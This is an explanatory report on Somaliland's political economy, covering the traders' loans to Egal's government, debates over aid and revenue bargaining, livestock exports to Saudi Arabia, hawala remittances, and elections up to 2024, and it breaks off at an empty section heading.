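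In a hypothetical case, a trader might pay the government $70 for a bundle of old notes that still bought $100 worth of goods in Mogadishu. He would keep the difference, minus the cost of carrying the notes south. The government would have $70 in hard currency for paper it had just declared worthless. Southerners probably bore some of the cost, because the influx of old notes would tend to push up prices in the south.

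The separate currency was a national symbol that made independence feel more real, and it gave the richest traders a financial stake in the survival of the government that issued it. Traders lent Egal the money to pay for more notes in 1996 and 1999. His successor, Dahir Rayale Kahin, could not get such loans when he issued more in 2002.

### What the money paid for

Besides supporting demobilisation, the 1993 loan helped strengthen the government's hold on Berbera. This secured the income Egal could use to repay his lenders and meet later bills.

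The $6 million loan was too small to buy out the militias by itself. It would have come to $120 for each of the 50,000 militiamen, or $1,000 for each of the 6,000 or so who went to the camp at Mandheera, which is more plausible as a start. But militiamen who gave up their guns for a place in the army needed wages every month, so Egal needed a regular income, and that meant customs. He also relied on elders to persuade local militias to disarm, and he drew these elders into the government's patronage to get their help.

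The traders' money helped the government pay for its side of that civil war as well as for disarming militias. According to Phillips, Egal spent the proceeds from the old banknotes on fighting the militias that held out at Hargeisa airport.

### Eubank's argument about aid

A more hopeful reading of these events is that they were a case of revenue bargaining, the exchange of tax payments for influence over how a government acts. Rulers who depend on taxes need people to keep producing, trading and paying, so those people can demand something in return, such as seats in a parliament. Rulers can ignore them if the money comes from oil or foreign aid instead.

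Eubank (2010) applied this idea to Somaliland in *Peace-Building without External Assistance*, a paper for the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute. He was trying to explain why studies of individual aid projects usually find that they work, while studies of whole countries find little clear benefit. Aid might be doing political damage that project evaluations miss. This is hard to test because nearly every country in sub-Saharan Africa has received aid since independence, and because donors change what they give in response to how a country is governed.

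Somaliland looked like a way around the problem. Donors excluded its government because of a general norm against secession, not because it governed badly. Eubank argued that the lack of aid affected its politics in these ways:

- The government had to get its money from business people, and trade in livestock depends on stability and on well-managed water and grazing. Their influence therefore favoured peace.
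- Many groups had roughly equal resources, and none could use foreign money to pull ahead. Leaders who tried to govern with a narrow coalition failed and had to bring in their opponents.
- People who had suffered under Siad Barre feared another predatory state. A government with no income of its own was less frightening, because it could not last without their support.

Eubank considered the last of these the most important.

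He also estimated how much aid the government had missed. He took aid of $47 a head, reduced it by 25 per cent to be cautious, and multiplied the resulting $35.25 by a population of 2 million to get $70.5 million a year. The government's budget ranged from $20 million to $40 million between 1999 and 2007, so this aid would have been roughly two to three and a half times everything it raised. For 1993 alone, he estimated $147.9 million, at least ten times the port money available to Egal.

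| Source of money | US dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Port income going to Egal's office | 10–15 million |
| Government budget, 1999–2007 | 20–40 million |
| Eubank's estimate of the aid forgone | 70.5 million |
| Eubank's estimate of the aid forgone in 1993 | 147.9 million |
| Aid to the territory in 2002, outside the budget | 30–43 million |
| Aid to the territory as the government estimated it, reported in 2009 | 79 million |

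Eubank is probably right that direct aid would have transformed the government's finances. A president with $147.9 million would have had little reason to court eight traders or haggle over Berbera. The comparison exaggerates the likely difference, because 1993 was the height of the international intervention in the south and so is a poor guide to normal aid. Donors also spend much of their money through their own projects, even in countries they recognise. But if only a third of the $70.5 million had gone into the treasury, that $23.5 million would still have been enough to more than double the budget in a lean year. The exact sum is uncertain, partly because estimates of the population run from 2 million to 3.5 million.

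The arithmetic cannot show whether it would have changed the government's behaviour. Eubank acknowledges that he worked from published literature, without interviews or fieldwork, and had to infer motives from circumstances because few outsiders had recorded the early political debates.

### Aid that bypassed the government

Somaliland always received some aid. In 2002, between $30 million and $43 million came through aid agencies and local organisations, about as much as the government raised itself, and none of it passed through the government's budget. Probably less than half was spent locally, because offices in Nairobi, foreign staff and other overheads took a large share. That could still have meant $15 million or more for wells, schools and clinics.

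Eubank reports these figures and considers them consistent with his argument, because officials could not spend the money on soldiers or supporters. This reply is fair but incomplete, because when an aid agency pays for a clinic, the government no longer has to raise taxes for it and can spend its own money on the army. Citizens then have less reason to demand services in return for their taxes.

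Egal also used access to Somaliland to draw aid he did not control towards his capital, Hargeisa. Local organisations in Borama had made their own arrangements with foreign agencies to run development projects. He threatened to bar the agencies from all of Somaliland unless they moved their headquarters to Hargeisa.

By 2009, the government estimated that Somaliland received about $79 million in aid a year, more than the $70.5 million in Eubank's calculation. The important difference between Somaliland and an ordinary aid recipient was therefore also that Somaliland's politicians did not hold the money, not just the amount. *Somaliland's increasing reliance on Western donors* explains that this partly changed after 2012, when a special fund allowed donors to finance the government without recognising it.

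When Egal visited Libya in 2000, its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, reportedly gave him $40 million. Gaddafi wanted him to lead a reunited Somalia, but Egal refused with great publicity when he got home. If the report is accurate, the gift matched the government's entire budget for a good year. It came after the main peace settlements, so it does not undermine Eubank's account of the 1990s, but it would make it too simple to say that the government lived wholly on its own taxpayers' money.

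### Taxes and representation

A larger problem with the idea that Somaliland's leaders traded representation for taxes is that the Borama conference distributed seats among the clans before Egal's government had begun to collect much revenue. The conference gave a share of the votes to the Dhulbahante and Warsangeli, who did not control Berbera and had little to offer the treasury. Clans received seats mainly because they could fight if they were left out.

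Eubank's point about groups of equal strength explains why each government had to widen its coalition more fully than his point about taxes does. Each would have had to do so even if oil had funded Somaliland's government, as long as no single clan controlled the oil.

The traders did bargain over revenue, and they asked for and got tax relief, cheap banknotes and a strong position in their markets. Ordinary people also paid for the government, because importers pass on customs duties in the price of rice and cloth. But shoppers do not hand that money to an official, so they cannot easily threaten to withhold it. Theories of revenue bargaining usually work best where many people pay taxes directly and the government must win their cooperation, whereas collecting duties at a port requires little cooperation.

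The need for local revenue has not been enough to produce elected governments across the Somali territories. Hagmann describes officials, clan militias and al-Shabaab, the jihadist group that controls parts of the south, all taxing goods to survive. They sometimes fight over the revenue and sometimes make concessions to local business.

The wish for recognition further complicates the comparison, because a government may hold elections to impress foreigners as well as to satisfy taxpayers. Egal argued in 1999 that Somaliland would not win recognition without multi-party politics. No one can cleanly separate the two motives in Somaliland's case.

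Still, the people who funded the government had power over it. Tuur's government collapsed after it lost Berbera's duties. Traders trusted Egal and lent to him repeatedly, but they did not trust Rayale and refused to lend to him. Rayale left a debt of $22 million when he lost office in 2010, a large sum for a government whose annual budget had recently been $40 million at most. Revenue bargaining did take place in Somaliland, but mostly with a few creditors who bargained mainly for themselves.

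### Collusion and oligarchy

Phillips thinks that what she calls collusion helped to end the fighting. Egal restricted large-scale business to people who supported his government. Their profits then depended on its survival, which gave them a reason to want order. She suggests that foreign donors would have found such deals unacceptable if they had been pressing for inclusive growth at the time.

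Elder, whose research included 110 interviews between 2015 and 2021, is far more critical. She calls Somaliland an "oligopolistic state", in which a few firms and politicians collude to limit competition and restrict the government's authority. In her account, the lenders and their allies rescued a poor government, but during the wars of the early 1990s they also took over ports and trade routes and pushed aside the Garhajis, who had been prominent in livestock, imports and aviation.

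She traces the traders' dislike of a strong state to Siad Barre. His socialist government had seized northern businesses and restricted trade, and the business people who backed the SNM were fighting for commercial freedom as well as for their clans. They therefore saw low taxes as part of the purpose of independence. On this view, Egal could not have built a tax system anyway, because some of his most important supporters had never wanted one.

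Djibouti had influence over Somaliland through the traders who worked in Djibouti, their banks and the communications links that Somaliland relied on. Elder describes Djibouti as Somaliland's patron state, and some people told her that it in effect owned Somaliland. But the loans came from private lenders rather than Djibouti's government, which did not pay Somaliland's army or guard its borders. Elder also says that Egal resisted Djibouti's influence more than later presidents did.

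Elder's evidence is strongest for the years after 2010. Company taxes were very low, even lower than in Somalia, because businesses often threatened to leave and governments feared they would. Companies presented charity as a substitute for tax, and some falsified reports of their donations. Under President Ahmed Mohamed Silanyo, elected in 2010, SomCable obtained exclusive control of fibre-optic cables for 30 years. Elder says this was in return for helping to finance his campaign. Former managers of Dahabshiil, a money-transfer company that had expanded into telecommunications and construction, ran several of Silanyo's ministries.

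The next president, Muse Bihi Abdi, treated companies' refusal to pay taxes as disloyalty. He cancelled contracts from Silanyo's time, including a 20-year agreement that had let six local firms import oil together. Elder reports that he also demanded majority shares in companies for himself and his associates. Many of his efforts failed, and he could not make the largest companies pay much more. Important business interests moved to the opposition, which won the parliamentary and local elections of 2021.

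Smaller businesses were less able to refuse taxes. *KYD4*, a researcher's account of Somaliland in 2019, found that they bore the brunt of taxation. It also describes a group of Somalilanders who returned from Malaysia hoping to invest in livestock-fattening farms and a meat plant in Burao. They gave up, and one of them blamed a livestock "cartel" for keeping the plant from opening. That investor was not neutral, but *Transnational business and domestic governance*, from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, also describes a closed market in which a small business and political elite often holds public authority.

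Elder and Phillips largely agree about what Egal did but disagree about how much harm it did, partly because they look at different periods. Without a deal with the traders in 1993, Egal's government would probably have had no money, like Tuur's. By 2010 the danger of collapse was smaller, but businesses still gave politicians money in return for private advantages. The original loan was not the only cause. Dahabshiil, so prominent under Silanyo, was not among the eight lenders, and any small trading economy has trouble taxing merchants who can move their business to a neighboring port. But the loan set terms that suited the richest firms, and later presidents found those terms hard to change.

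### The budget in 2026

Customs still provide most of the government's money. *Somaliland's Ministry of Finance and UNICEF Review Fiscal Space* (Saxafi Media, 2026) reports figures from a public finance workshop that the ministry and UNICEF held in Hargeisa in November 2026. Customs made up about 73 per cent of central government revenue in those figures, and inland taxes made up the other 27 per cent.

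This makes the budget vulnerable to events far from Somaliland. If ships avoid the Gulf of Aden or imports fall for some other reason, the government has less money for salaries and services. The UNICEF studies recommended raising more money from inland taxes and spending it more efficiently on education, health, water and social protection, which compete for funds with security, administration and infrastructure. The revenue shares do not show how the government divides its spending between security and education.

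Preparation of the 2027 budget began in July 2026, when the finance minister took his priorities to a committee of the elected lower house, according to allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026). Saxafi Media's *Somaliland Advances Customs Reform, Sets Out Modernization Agenda for 2027–2030* (2026) reports that the ministry is also planning a new customs strategy for 2027–2030, with updated laws and more electronic processing. These changes could increase customs revenue, but they would not reduce the government's dependence on it.

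For that, the government needs to collect more inside the country. On 1 December 2026 the finance ministry began training tax officials in the Hargeisa area to apply a revised revenue law, with support from the African Development Bank (Saxafi Media, *Somaliland Finance Ministry Launches Revenue Law Training*, 2026). Better-trained collectors may get more from shops and small firms, but they will have a harder time with the largest companies, which have kept their taxes low for years by threatening to take their business elsewhere.

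## Livestock exports and money sent home by emigrants

The government's customs revenue depends on imports, and importers have to pay in dollars because foreign suppliers do not accept Somaliland's shillings. The dollars come mainly from traders who sell live animals to Arab countries, above all Saudi Arabia, and from emigrants who send money to their relatives.

Livestock accounts for 60–65 per cent of Somaliland's economic output, 85 per cent of its export earnings and over 70 per cent of its jobs, according to *Saudi Arabia end-market requirements and the implications for Somaliland livestock exports* (Mugunieri, Mtimet and colleagues, 2016). In 2014 Somaliland exported 3.1 million sheep and goats, 250,000 cattle and 60,000 camels. By the paper's estimate, these were worth about $426 million and brought the government $15.5 million in taxes.

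The value of these exports is uncertain. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counted more animals for Somalia as a whole in 2014 but valued them at only $360 million, according to UN News' *Somalia registers record export of livestock in 2014*. Counts of animals at the port are probably more reliable than estimates of their price.

### From the herder to the exporter

A herder who brings a goat to market sells it through a licensed broker, or *dallaal*, who negotiates the price and guarantees that the goat is not stolen. *Market at Km zero* (2017), by the Italian aid organisation Terra Nuova, explains that each broker acts for his sub-clan, whose sellers gather around him in one part of the market. He records every sale so that a buyer can trace the previous owner. He takes a fixed commission on each sale he closes and shares the rest equally with the other brokers from his sub-clan.

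Livestock brokers vouch for sellers, which largely takes the place of contracts and courts. A buyer who finds that he has bought a stolen goat may never have met the herder, but he knows the broker and can go to the broker's relatives. Terra Nuova reports that traders almost never break their agreements. That may be too optimistic, but a broker who vouched for thieves would soon lose his customers.

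Credit also depends on personal ties. *Livestock Trade in the Djibouti, Somali and Ethiopian Borderlands* (Majid, 2010) describes herders who hand over animals before they are paid and traders who supply herders with goods on credit. Clan relations make these loans safer but also make it hard to switch to a more profitable route.

About half of the sheep and goats exported through Berbera come from Ethiopia's Somali Region. Many belong to herders of the Ogaden clan, and Isaaq traders take them to the port. In 2002 an Ogaden rebel movement accused Somaliland of handing over innocent Ogadeni civilians to Ethiopia and called for attacks on Isaaq trucks. *Jostling for Trade* (Eid 2014) reports that up to 88 trucks were burned. Traders told Eid that such conflicts had little effect on the trade because traders changed routes.

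Ethiopia regards most of this trade as smuggling. In 2010 it opened new customs posts along the border and began confiscating animals. Traders in the border town of Togwajale abandoned a modern market on the Ethiopian side and moved about 500 metres into Somaliland. Large traders coped better than herders, many of whom accepted lower prices at local markets rather than risk losing their animals at the border. Eid found that middlemen who bought in remote markets and resold in larger ones made as much as 40 per cent.

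About 18 Somaliland companies exported animals to Saudi Arabia in the mid-2010s, and two of them controlled roughly 90 per cent of the trade. Musa, Wasonga and Mtimet, in *Factors influencing livestock export in Somaliland's terminal markets*, counted an average of three active exporters a month in the sheep and goat markets of Hargeisa and Burao between 2008 and 2017. The cattle market at Togwajale, which mainly serves Yemen and Oman, had an average of 52. Herders selling sheep therefore have much less chance than those selling cattle to use one exporter's offer to get a better price from another.

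### Quarantine, the voyage and the Saudi market

Government vets at the larger markets reject sick animals and issue permits for the journey to Berbera, where exporters rest the animals for at least 48 hours. Staff at a quarantine station examine and vaccinate them, and a laboratory tests samples for diseases such as foot-and-mouth and Rift Valley fever. The station and the livestock ministry each issue a health certificate, and the Chamber of Commerce certifies where the animals came from.

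The voyage to Jeddah, Saudi Arabia's main Red Sea port, takes about three and a half days. Saudi vets inspect the animals on board, and officials check the papers and order another laboratory test. If the animals fail, the Somaliland exporter pays to bring them home. Eid reports that Saudi Arabia sent back two ships carrying thousands of animals in September and October 2012 alone.

Mugunieri and colleagues estimated the costs from interviews with traders. For a top-grade sheep or goat outside the pilgrimage season, in February 2014, they were:

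| Item | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Purchase in Somaliland | 85.00 |
| Handling, taxes and other charges in Somaliland | 8.50 |
| Shipping, including feed and water | 5.50 |
| Charges at Jeddah port | 0.50 |
| Fattening in Saudi Arabia | 5.00 |
| **Total cost** | **104.50** |
| Retail price in Jeddah | 130.00 |
| **Margin for exporter and importer together** | **25.50** |

The Somaliland charges include a government tax of $3.50. Exporters made about $5 a head, although the researchers could not establish exactly how the exporters and their Saudi partners divided the margin. The table does not account for animals that die, and each death cancels the profit on about five others.

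Exporters have little legal protection if a Saudi partner does not pay. Some partners pay when the ship lands, while others wait until they have sold the animals, so the exporter is in effect lending to them. Exporters sometimes add cheaper, thinner animals to increase their profit, but they usually keep these below 20 per cent of the shipment. If the Saudi partner thinks a shipment is poor, he renegotiates the price of all of it, and he may drop an exporter who keeps sending poor shipments.

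Demand peaks before the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, when pilgrims sacrifice animals. The Islamic Development Bank, acting for the Saudi government, issues a tender for sheep and goats at a set price. Large Saudi traders win the contracts and finance the purchases, and the big Somaliland exporters act as their agents. In September 2014 Somaliland sent just over a million sheep and goats to Saudi Arabia, more than 40 per cent of the year's total.

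Somali sheep suit this market because they are small and cheap. They weigh 20–22 kilograms, barely half as much as Sudanese or Australian sheep, but one counts as a full sacrifice for one person. Saudi importers also make large profits on sheep they bought months earlier and sell outside the tender, when prices rise by over 40 per cent and the Somaliland exporters no longer own the animals.

### The Saudi import bans

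Saudi Arabia has repeatedly stopped this trade. It banned Somali cattle in 1983 because of rinderpest, a cattle disease. In February 1998 it banned livestock from the region for 14 months over Rift Valley fever, a mosquito-borne viral disease that can kill animals and people. After an outbreak in Saudi Arabia and Yemen in September 2000, the Gulf states imposed another ban. Most lifted it within about a year, but Saudi Arabia kept it until November 2009.

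The effect on Berbera was severe. The port had exported about two million sheep and goats in 1999. Eid writes that exports had fallen to 50,000 by 2003, but he also gives port figures of 563,107 for that year and just over a million for 2005. The port figures better fit Majid's account of a steady recovery as Saudi Arabia increasingly tolerated unofficial imports, many of them through other countries.

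Many Somalilanders suspected that the ban was political. In 2009, The National's *Somaliland farmers are allowed back into the fold* cited an economist at the University of Hargeisa who said that Arab states opposed independence and had used the fever as an excuse. Livestock experts whom Majid consulted also doubted that health was the only reason, since Saudi Arabia let in unofficial imports, and exporting ports applied quarantine rules loosely. But hostility to secession is a weak explanation for the ban itself, because the ban also covered Bosaso, the port of Puntland, which does not seek independence, and the other Gulf states reopened their markets without recognising Somaliland.

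Somaliland's lack of recognition made the Saudi livestock ban harder to end. According to Eid, the Saudi government refused to negotiate with an unrecognised state, so Djibouti negotiated instead. Djibouti built a quarantine station with a Saudi investor, finished it in October 2004 and won sole official access to the Saudi market in late 2006. Its exports of sheep and goats rose from a few thousand a year to about 1.5 million in 2007, and many of the animals came from Berbera.

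After complaining that Djibouti was stealing its trade, Somaliland's government copied Djibouti's approach. In 2007 it signed a contract with Said Suleiman al-Jabiri, a Saudi investor, who built a quarantine station at Berbera for $5 million in return for the sole right to export livestock, at a fixed price. Traders were furious and smuggled animals out through small ports, which cost the government customs revenue.

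The National reported that the government allowed competition in 2008. Eid says al-Jabiri kept his monopoly after the ban ended. Both could be right if the government opened only the trade with other countries.

Saudi Arabia lifted the ban a few months after al-Jabiri finished the station in 2009. Reuters' *Somali livestock exports to jump as Saudi ban ends* (2009) also linked the timing to the kingdom's need for meat for the Hajj that month. Lifting the ban was probably possible because of the station and urgent because of the approaching pilgrimage. In IRIN's *Saudi livestock move boosts Somaliland economy* (2009), one broker said that daily sales in Hargeisa's market had risen from about 1,500 sheep to more than 16,000 animals.

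The monopoly became an issue in the 2010 presidential election. Silanyo promised to admit other investors, and after he won, a Saudi investor and a Somaliland businessman opened a second station that November. The Cattle Site's *Horn Of Africa To Double Livestock Exports To Saudi* reports that a Saudi delegation later inspected both stations and declared that they met international standards. Saudi officials could thus approve a private company's facilities without accepting the authority of Somaliland's government.

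This arrangement did not protect the trade for long. *Missing the state* (2018), based on interviews with people in the livestock trade, found that Somaliland and Saudi Arabia still had no formal trade relationship and that privatisation had brought new constraints. Saudi Arabia imposed another ban in late 2016, again citing animal health, but suspended it for the Hajj seasons. The suspensions are hard to explain on health grounds, because the Hajj brings in the most animals and the largest crowds.

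Mtimet, Wanyoike and colleagues (2021), in *Zoonotic diseases and the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated that the partial ban cost Somaliland's livestock sector and government $770 million over five years. Livestock producers, most of them herders, bore about 54 per cent of this. The researchers estimated that the pandemic, when Saudi Arabia admitted very few pilgrims, cost another $42 million. Traders looked for other buyers and sent 15,000 goats to Oman in May 2018, according to Radio Ergo's *Somaliland livestock trade boosted by new export market in Oman* (2018).

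### Recent exports and the effect of drought

In April 2026 Somaliland's livestock minister said that 3.7 million animals had left Berbera in the past year, according to Horn Tribune's *Somaliland's Livestock Exports Surge to Record 3.7m Animals in One Year* (2026). That is about 9 per cent more than in 2014. With the same mix of animals and the same prices as in 2014, these exports would be worth around $460 million, but prices have probably changed a great deal.

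Live animal exports from Somalia as a whole rose from $311.1 million in 2018 to $970 million in 2024, according to central bank figures cited in Food Business MEA's *Somalia eyes US$1B in livestock exports by end of 2025*. Dawan Africa's *Somalia's livestock exports surge as rivals retreat* attributes part of the growth to the civil war in Sudan, the main rival in the Saudi market, and to Australia's decision to export fewer live sheep.

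Drought reduced cattle sales in Somaliland's main export markets from 2008 to 2017 but had no clear effect on sales of sheep and goats. Musa and colleagues found this by comparing monthly sales with droughts, bans, the Hajj and other possible causes. Traders still collected millions of sheep and goats during the severe drought of 2016 and 2017. The researchers suggest that this is because half of the animals come from Ethiopia, where rain may have fallen even when it failed in Somaliland.

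Livestock exports can stay steady even while Somaliland's own herders are losing animals. A herder whose pasture has failed may sell good breeding stock, which raises exports that year but leaves him with fewer young animals later. The number of animals leaving Berbera is therefore a poor measure of herders' welfare, though it is a good measure of how exporters are doing.

### How a remittance reaches a phone in Hargeisa

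Many who fled the north in 1988 later settled in Britain, North America, Scandinavia and the Gulf. They and their children send money home mostly by hawala, a system that operates outside or alongside banks. Trusted agents pay out money for one another and settle their accounts later. Dahabshiil is one of the largest Somali hawala firms.

Suppose a woman in London wants to send $200 to her brother in Hargeisa. She shows a money-transfer company's agent her identification and pays $210, including a fee. The agent sends her brother's name and phone number to the company's Hargeisa office, which pays him $200 from dollars it already holds. He can have the money within minutes, before any money has left London.

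The Hargeisa office is now $200 short, and the London agent holds $200 of the company's money. The agent puts the money in a bank, and the company transfers it, along with many other customers' payments, to a trading centre such as Dubai. A Hargeisa importer who wants to buy rice in Dubai can then give the company's Hargeisa office dollars in cash, and the company pays his supplier from its money in Dubai. The importer's cash replaces the dollars the office paid out, and he doesn't need a letter of credit from a foreign bank.

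The brother may never handle cash, because the transfer company can credit the $200 to his mobile money account. He can pay a shop by entering its number and a secret code, which works on a basic phone, or withdraw cash from an agent. Telesom, a Somaliland phone company, launched a mobile money service called Zaad in 2009, and Dahabshiil's phone company, Somtel, later started a rival. The accounts hold dollars, so people don't need to carry thick bundles of shilling notes, but this also reduces demand for the government's own currency.

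*State Collapse, Informal Networks, and the Dilemma of State Building in Somalia* argues that northern leaders built peace partly by winning the trust of hawala businessmen, who had made large profits from remittances and foreign currency. It also argues that a government gains strength when it can both encourage and tax private business. Somaliland has been better at encouraging business than at taxing it.

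Emigrants also invest in houses, shops and companies. Clingendael's researchers found that transnational entrepreneurs who used private money for public purposes had become politically influential, in and out of office.

### How much money arrives

Nobody knows how much money emigrants send to Somaliland, because transfer companies keep their figures secret, travellers carry cash, and the same companies move both family support and traders' capital. The World Bank's figure for Somalia in the early 2020s was about $1.7 billion a year, but it does not show Somaliland's share. An estimate of $200 million for Somaliland dates from around 2009 and is too old to use.

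The share of households that depend on the money is just as uncertain. In 2013 aid agencies commonly said that about 40 per cent of people across all the Somali territories relied on remittances, a figure they were using in a campaign to keep the transfers open. Surveys of who receives money from abroad may also miss people who benefit, because families often share it with relatives. Remittances clearly support a large minority of households, but there is not enough evidence to give a precise current percentage for Somaliland.

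### When banks closed the companies' accounts

A hawala company can take cash in London and pay it out in Hargeisa without a bank, but it normally needs a bank to move the money it collects to Dubai. In November 2001, the United States accused al-Barakaat, then the largest Somali transfer company, of financing terrorism and had its offices and accounts shut down. Many customers lost access to their money. Staff of the US commission on the September 11 attacks later found that investigators had not substantiated the charge. Rival companies, including Dahabshiil, took over much of the business.

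After US authorities imposed $1.9 billion in penalties on HSBC in 2012 for weak controls on money laundering, other banks began to drop customers who seemed risky. Money transfer companies brought banks little in fees but could expose them to very large fines. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money transfer businesses in Britain, including Dahabshiil, that it would close their accounts. Dahabshiil won a court order that delayed the closure and reached a settlement with the bank in 2014. Merchants Bank of California, which handled a large share of transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed its Somali accounts in February 2015, and Westpac in Australia did the same soon afterwards.

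Money transfer companies kept sending emigrants' money home by finding smaller banks, working through other transfer firms or flying cash to Dubai. These methods were less secure and could cost more, and cash is harder for the authorities to trace than a bank transfer.

### How far this is self-reliance

Phillips lists self-reliance among the ideas Somalilanders hold about themselves, and they have good reason to believe it. Herders, traders and emigrants earn the dollars that pay for Somaliland's imports. This money does not come from a foreign government, so no patron can demand control of policy in return for it.

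Somalilanders have limited control over the conditions on which they earn export income. Elder stresses Somaliland's dependence on income from trade and security, and Musa (2019) argues in *From trust to oligopoly* that informal institutions kept livestock exports going after 1991 but could not replace formal ones in international trade. The history of import bans on Somaliland's livestock supports Musa's argument, because brokers who could assure buyers in Burao that a sheep was not stolen could not guarantee its health to the Saudi government.

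Livestock exports are more vulnerable to disruption than remittances. Saudi Arabia took about 79 per cent of Somaliland's sheep and goat exports in 2014, and no other country could have replaced it quickly. Remittances come from many emigrants in many countries, who have personal reasons to keep sending money, but the transfers pass through a few companies and banks. Emigrants' children may also send less as their ties to relatives in Somaliland weaken.

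Somaliland's government survived nine years without official access to its main export market, which suggests that the economy can absorb a severe shock. Herders bore much of the loss. Recognition would have helped Somaliland in the negotiations but would not have given it control over them. Djibouti, which every major government recognises, still waited two years after finishing its quarantine station before Saudi Arabia let its animals in.

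## Elections, delays and transfers of power

Clan delegates chose Somaliland's president at Borama in 1993 and again at Hargeisa in 1997. Voters have chosen the president since 2003 and have twice voted a sitting president out. Each vote has taken place months or years after its legal date, because the unelected Guurti can extend the terms of the president, the lower house, the local councils and its own members.

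### Why Egal wanted elections

In May 1999 Egal announced a plan to replace clan nomination with competition between parties, which he presented as a condition of recognition. Walls and Kibble (2010), in *Beyond Polarity*, distinguish between politicians who treated democracy as a means to recognition and a public that mostly wanted it for its own sake. They thought linking democracy to recognition was risky, because a government that holds elections to impress foreigners may decide that elections are enough and keep jailing its critics.

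Egal also had domestic reasons to hold elections. The clans had meant the beel system to last three years, and the 1991 charter had promised a referendum on a constitution. His conduct of the 1997 Hargeisa conference had damaged people's trust in conferences. Donors did not push him towards elections. According to Crisis Group's 2003 report *Somaliland*, they were reluctant to give even token help in case it looked like support for independence.

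The constitution took years to write because Egal and parliament had each produced a draft. In 2000 a 45-member joint committee agreed on a text that gave the president most of the powers he wanted and gave parliament more control over money and appointments.

### The referendum of 2001

Somalilanders voted on the constitution on 31 May 2001. Its first article reaffirmed independence, which was the main issue for most voters. Officials announced that 97 per cent had voted yes. One of President Egal's ministers later said the result ended Egal's own doubts about independence.

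The official referendum figures are doubtful. Officials reported about 1.183 million yes votes out of nearly 1.19 million, or over 99 per cent. They put turnout at about 66 per cent, which implies some 1.8 million eligible voters. That is hard to believe unless the highest population estimates, around 3.5 million, are right. Fewer than half a million people voted in each of the next two elections.

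The ballot boxes were open, which compromised the secrecy of the vote, so people whose neighbours regarded "no" as a vote for Mogadishu had good reason to be careful. Turnout was especially low in the Harti areas of the east, where foreign observers suspected a boycott. They pointed out that two-thirds of the electorate had endorsed independence even if every absent voter opposed it, but this assumes the official turnout was accurate.

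The referendum probably reflected strong support for independence in the centre and west, but it did not show whether people trusted Egal to run fair elections. That August he survived a no-confidence motion by one vote, and a group of elders demanded a new clan conference. The government reacted harshly, and civic and religious leaders had to mediate to prevent fighting.

### Three parties

The constitution allows only three political parties and forbids parties based on a clan or region. The limit, which follows a Nigerian precedent, means that each party has to win support from several clans. If every clan had its own party, an election would do little more than show how large each clan is.

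New groups begin as "political associations". Under the original rules they competed in local elections, and the three with the most votes became the national parties, which alone could contest presidential and parliamentary elections. A licence lasts ten years, according to Somaliland Chronicle. The electoral law also required an association to win 20 per cent of the vote in each of the six regions. Critics expected only Egal's party to manage this, but the authorities applied the law flexibly. Regional results in Kireev's *Somaliland. Presidential Election 2003* show how demanding the rule was, since the third party, UCID, passed 20 per cent only in Hargeisa.

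Six associations contested the first local elections on 15 December 2002, and 453,902 people voted. The winners were:

- UDUB, which Egal had founded and which used government money and officials in its campaign;
- Kulmiye, led by Ahmed Mohamed Silanyo, a former chairman of the SNM;
- UCID, led by Faysal Ali Warabe, an engineer from Finland who promised a Scandinavian welfare state.

Crisis Group found little to distinguish the associations except their leaders and the clans that supported them. There was no voter register, so officials marked voters with ink to stop them voting twice. The Academy for Peace and Development, a research organisation in Hargeisa, brought the rivals together, at first monthly and then almost daily, and helped them agree on a code of conduct.

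The three-party limit protects parties that already have a licence. In 2007 the government jailed the leaders of a new association, Qaran, for breaking it, although they argued that the law let them register as an association. Mediators eventually secured their release. Licensing votes have since changed the three parties twice. Waddani replaced UDUB after the 2012 local elections, and Kaah replaced UCID in November 2024 in a separate ballot on the same day as the presidential election.

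### The elections and their results

Egal died during surgery in South Africa on 3 May 2002. Under the rule then in force, the speaker of the Guurti should have taken over until parliament elected a president. The leaders of parliament and the cabinet wanted to avoid a vacuum, so they instead applied an article meant for later use and swore in the vice-president, Dahir Rayale Kahin, by sunset. Their decision gave the presidency to a member of the Gadabursi, a much smaller group than the Isaaq, and nobody fought over it.

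Rayale then stood for election as UDUB's candidate. The table gives the national results since then.

| Election | Result | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| President, April 2003 | Rayale 42.08%, Silanyo 42.07%, Warabe 15.85% | 80 votes, as first declared |
| Lower house, September 2005 | UDUB 33 seats, Kulmiye 28, UCID 21 | 5 seats |
| President, June 2010 | Silanyo 49.6%, Rayale 33.2%, Warabe 17.2% | 16 points |
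| President, November 2017 | Muse Bihi Abdi (Kulmiye) 55.1%, Irro (Waddani) 40.7%, Warabe 4.2% | 14 points |
| Lower house, May 2021 | Waddani 31 seats, Kulmiye 30, UCID 21 | 1 seat |
| President, November 2024 | Irro 63.9%, Bihi 34.8% | 29 points |

In 2003 the electoral commission gave Rayale 205,595 votes and Silanyo 205,515. Many people had expected Silanyo's party, Kulmiye, to win, and Chatham House's *Somaliland Democracy Threatened* notes that there were many allegations of malpractice. African Rights' *Uncertain Times in Somaliland* (2003) reports disturbances in Burao and Gebiley, where Kulmiye had done well. The Supreme Court upheld the result and raised Rayale's lead from 80 votes to just over 200. Somaliland had no voter register, so nobody could show who would have won an honest count.

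In CIIR's *Further steps to democracy*, international observers contrasted the calm voting in Somaliland's 2005 election with the violence around Ethiopia's election that year. The two opposition parties together won a majority in the lower house, but when the house refused to approve a budget on Rayale's terms, he went on governing much as before.

The next presidential election was due in April 2008 but took place in June 2010. Much of the delay came from an attempt to build the first voter register. The parties on both sides helped people register more than once, according to *Reflections and Lessons of Somaliland's Two Decades of Sustained Peace* (2012) by SORADI, a Hargeisa research institute. In 2009 Rayale and the commission announced that they would abandon the register, just after the opposition had agreed to use it. In September the government closed the lower house to stop a debate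 on impeaching Rayale. Protesters burned police vehicles, and the police shot several people dead.

Local mediators and a foreign delegation, speaking through Ethiopia's foreign minister, then persuaded the parties to sign a six-point agreement. It restored the voter register, brought back foreign assistance and provided for new electoral commissioners. Rayale had abandoned almost everything he had announced. The following year he lost the election and handed over power.

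Silanyo did not stand again in 2017, and his party's candidate, Bihi, defeated Abdirahman Mohamed Abdullahi, known as Irro, a former diplomat who had been speaker of the lower house for twelve years. In 2021 Waddani and UCID together won a majority in the lower house and on the local councils, although Kulmiye won more council seats than any other party. Irro defeated Bihi in 2024.

### Why losers accepted defeat

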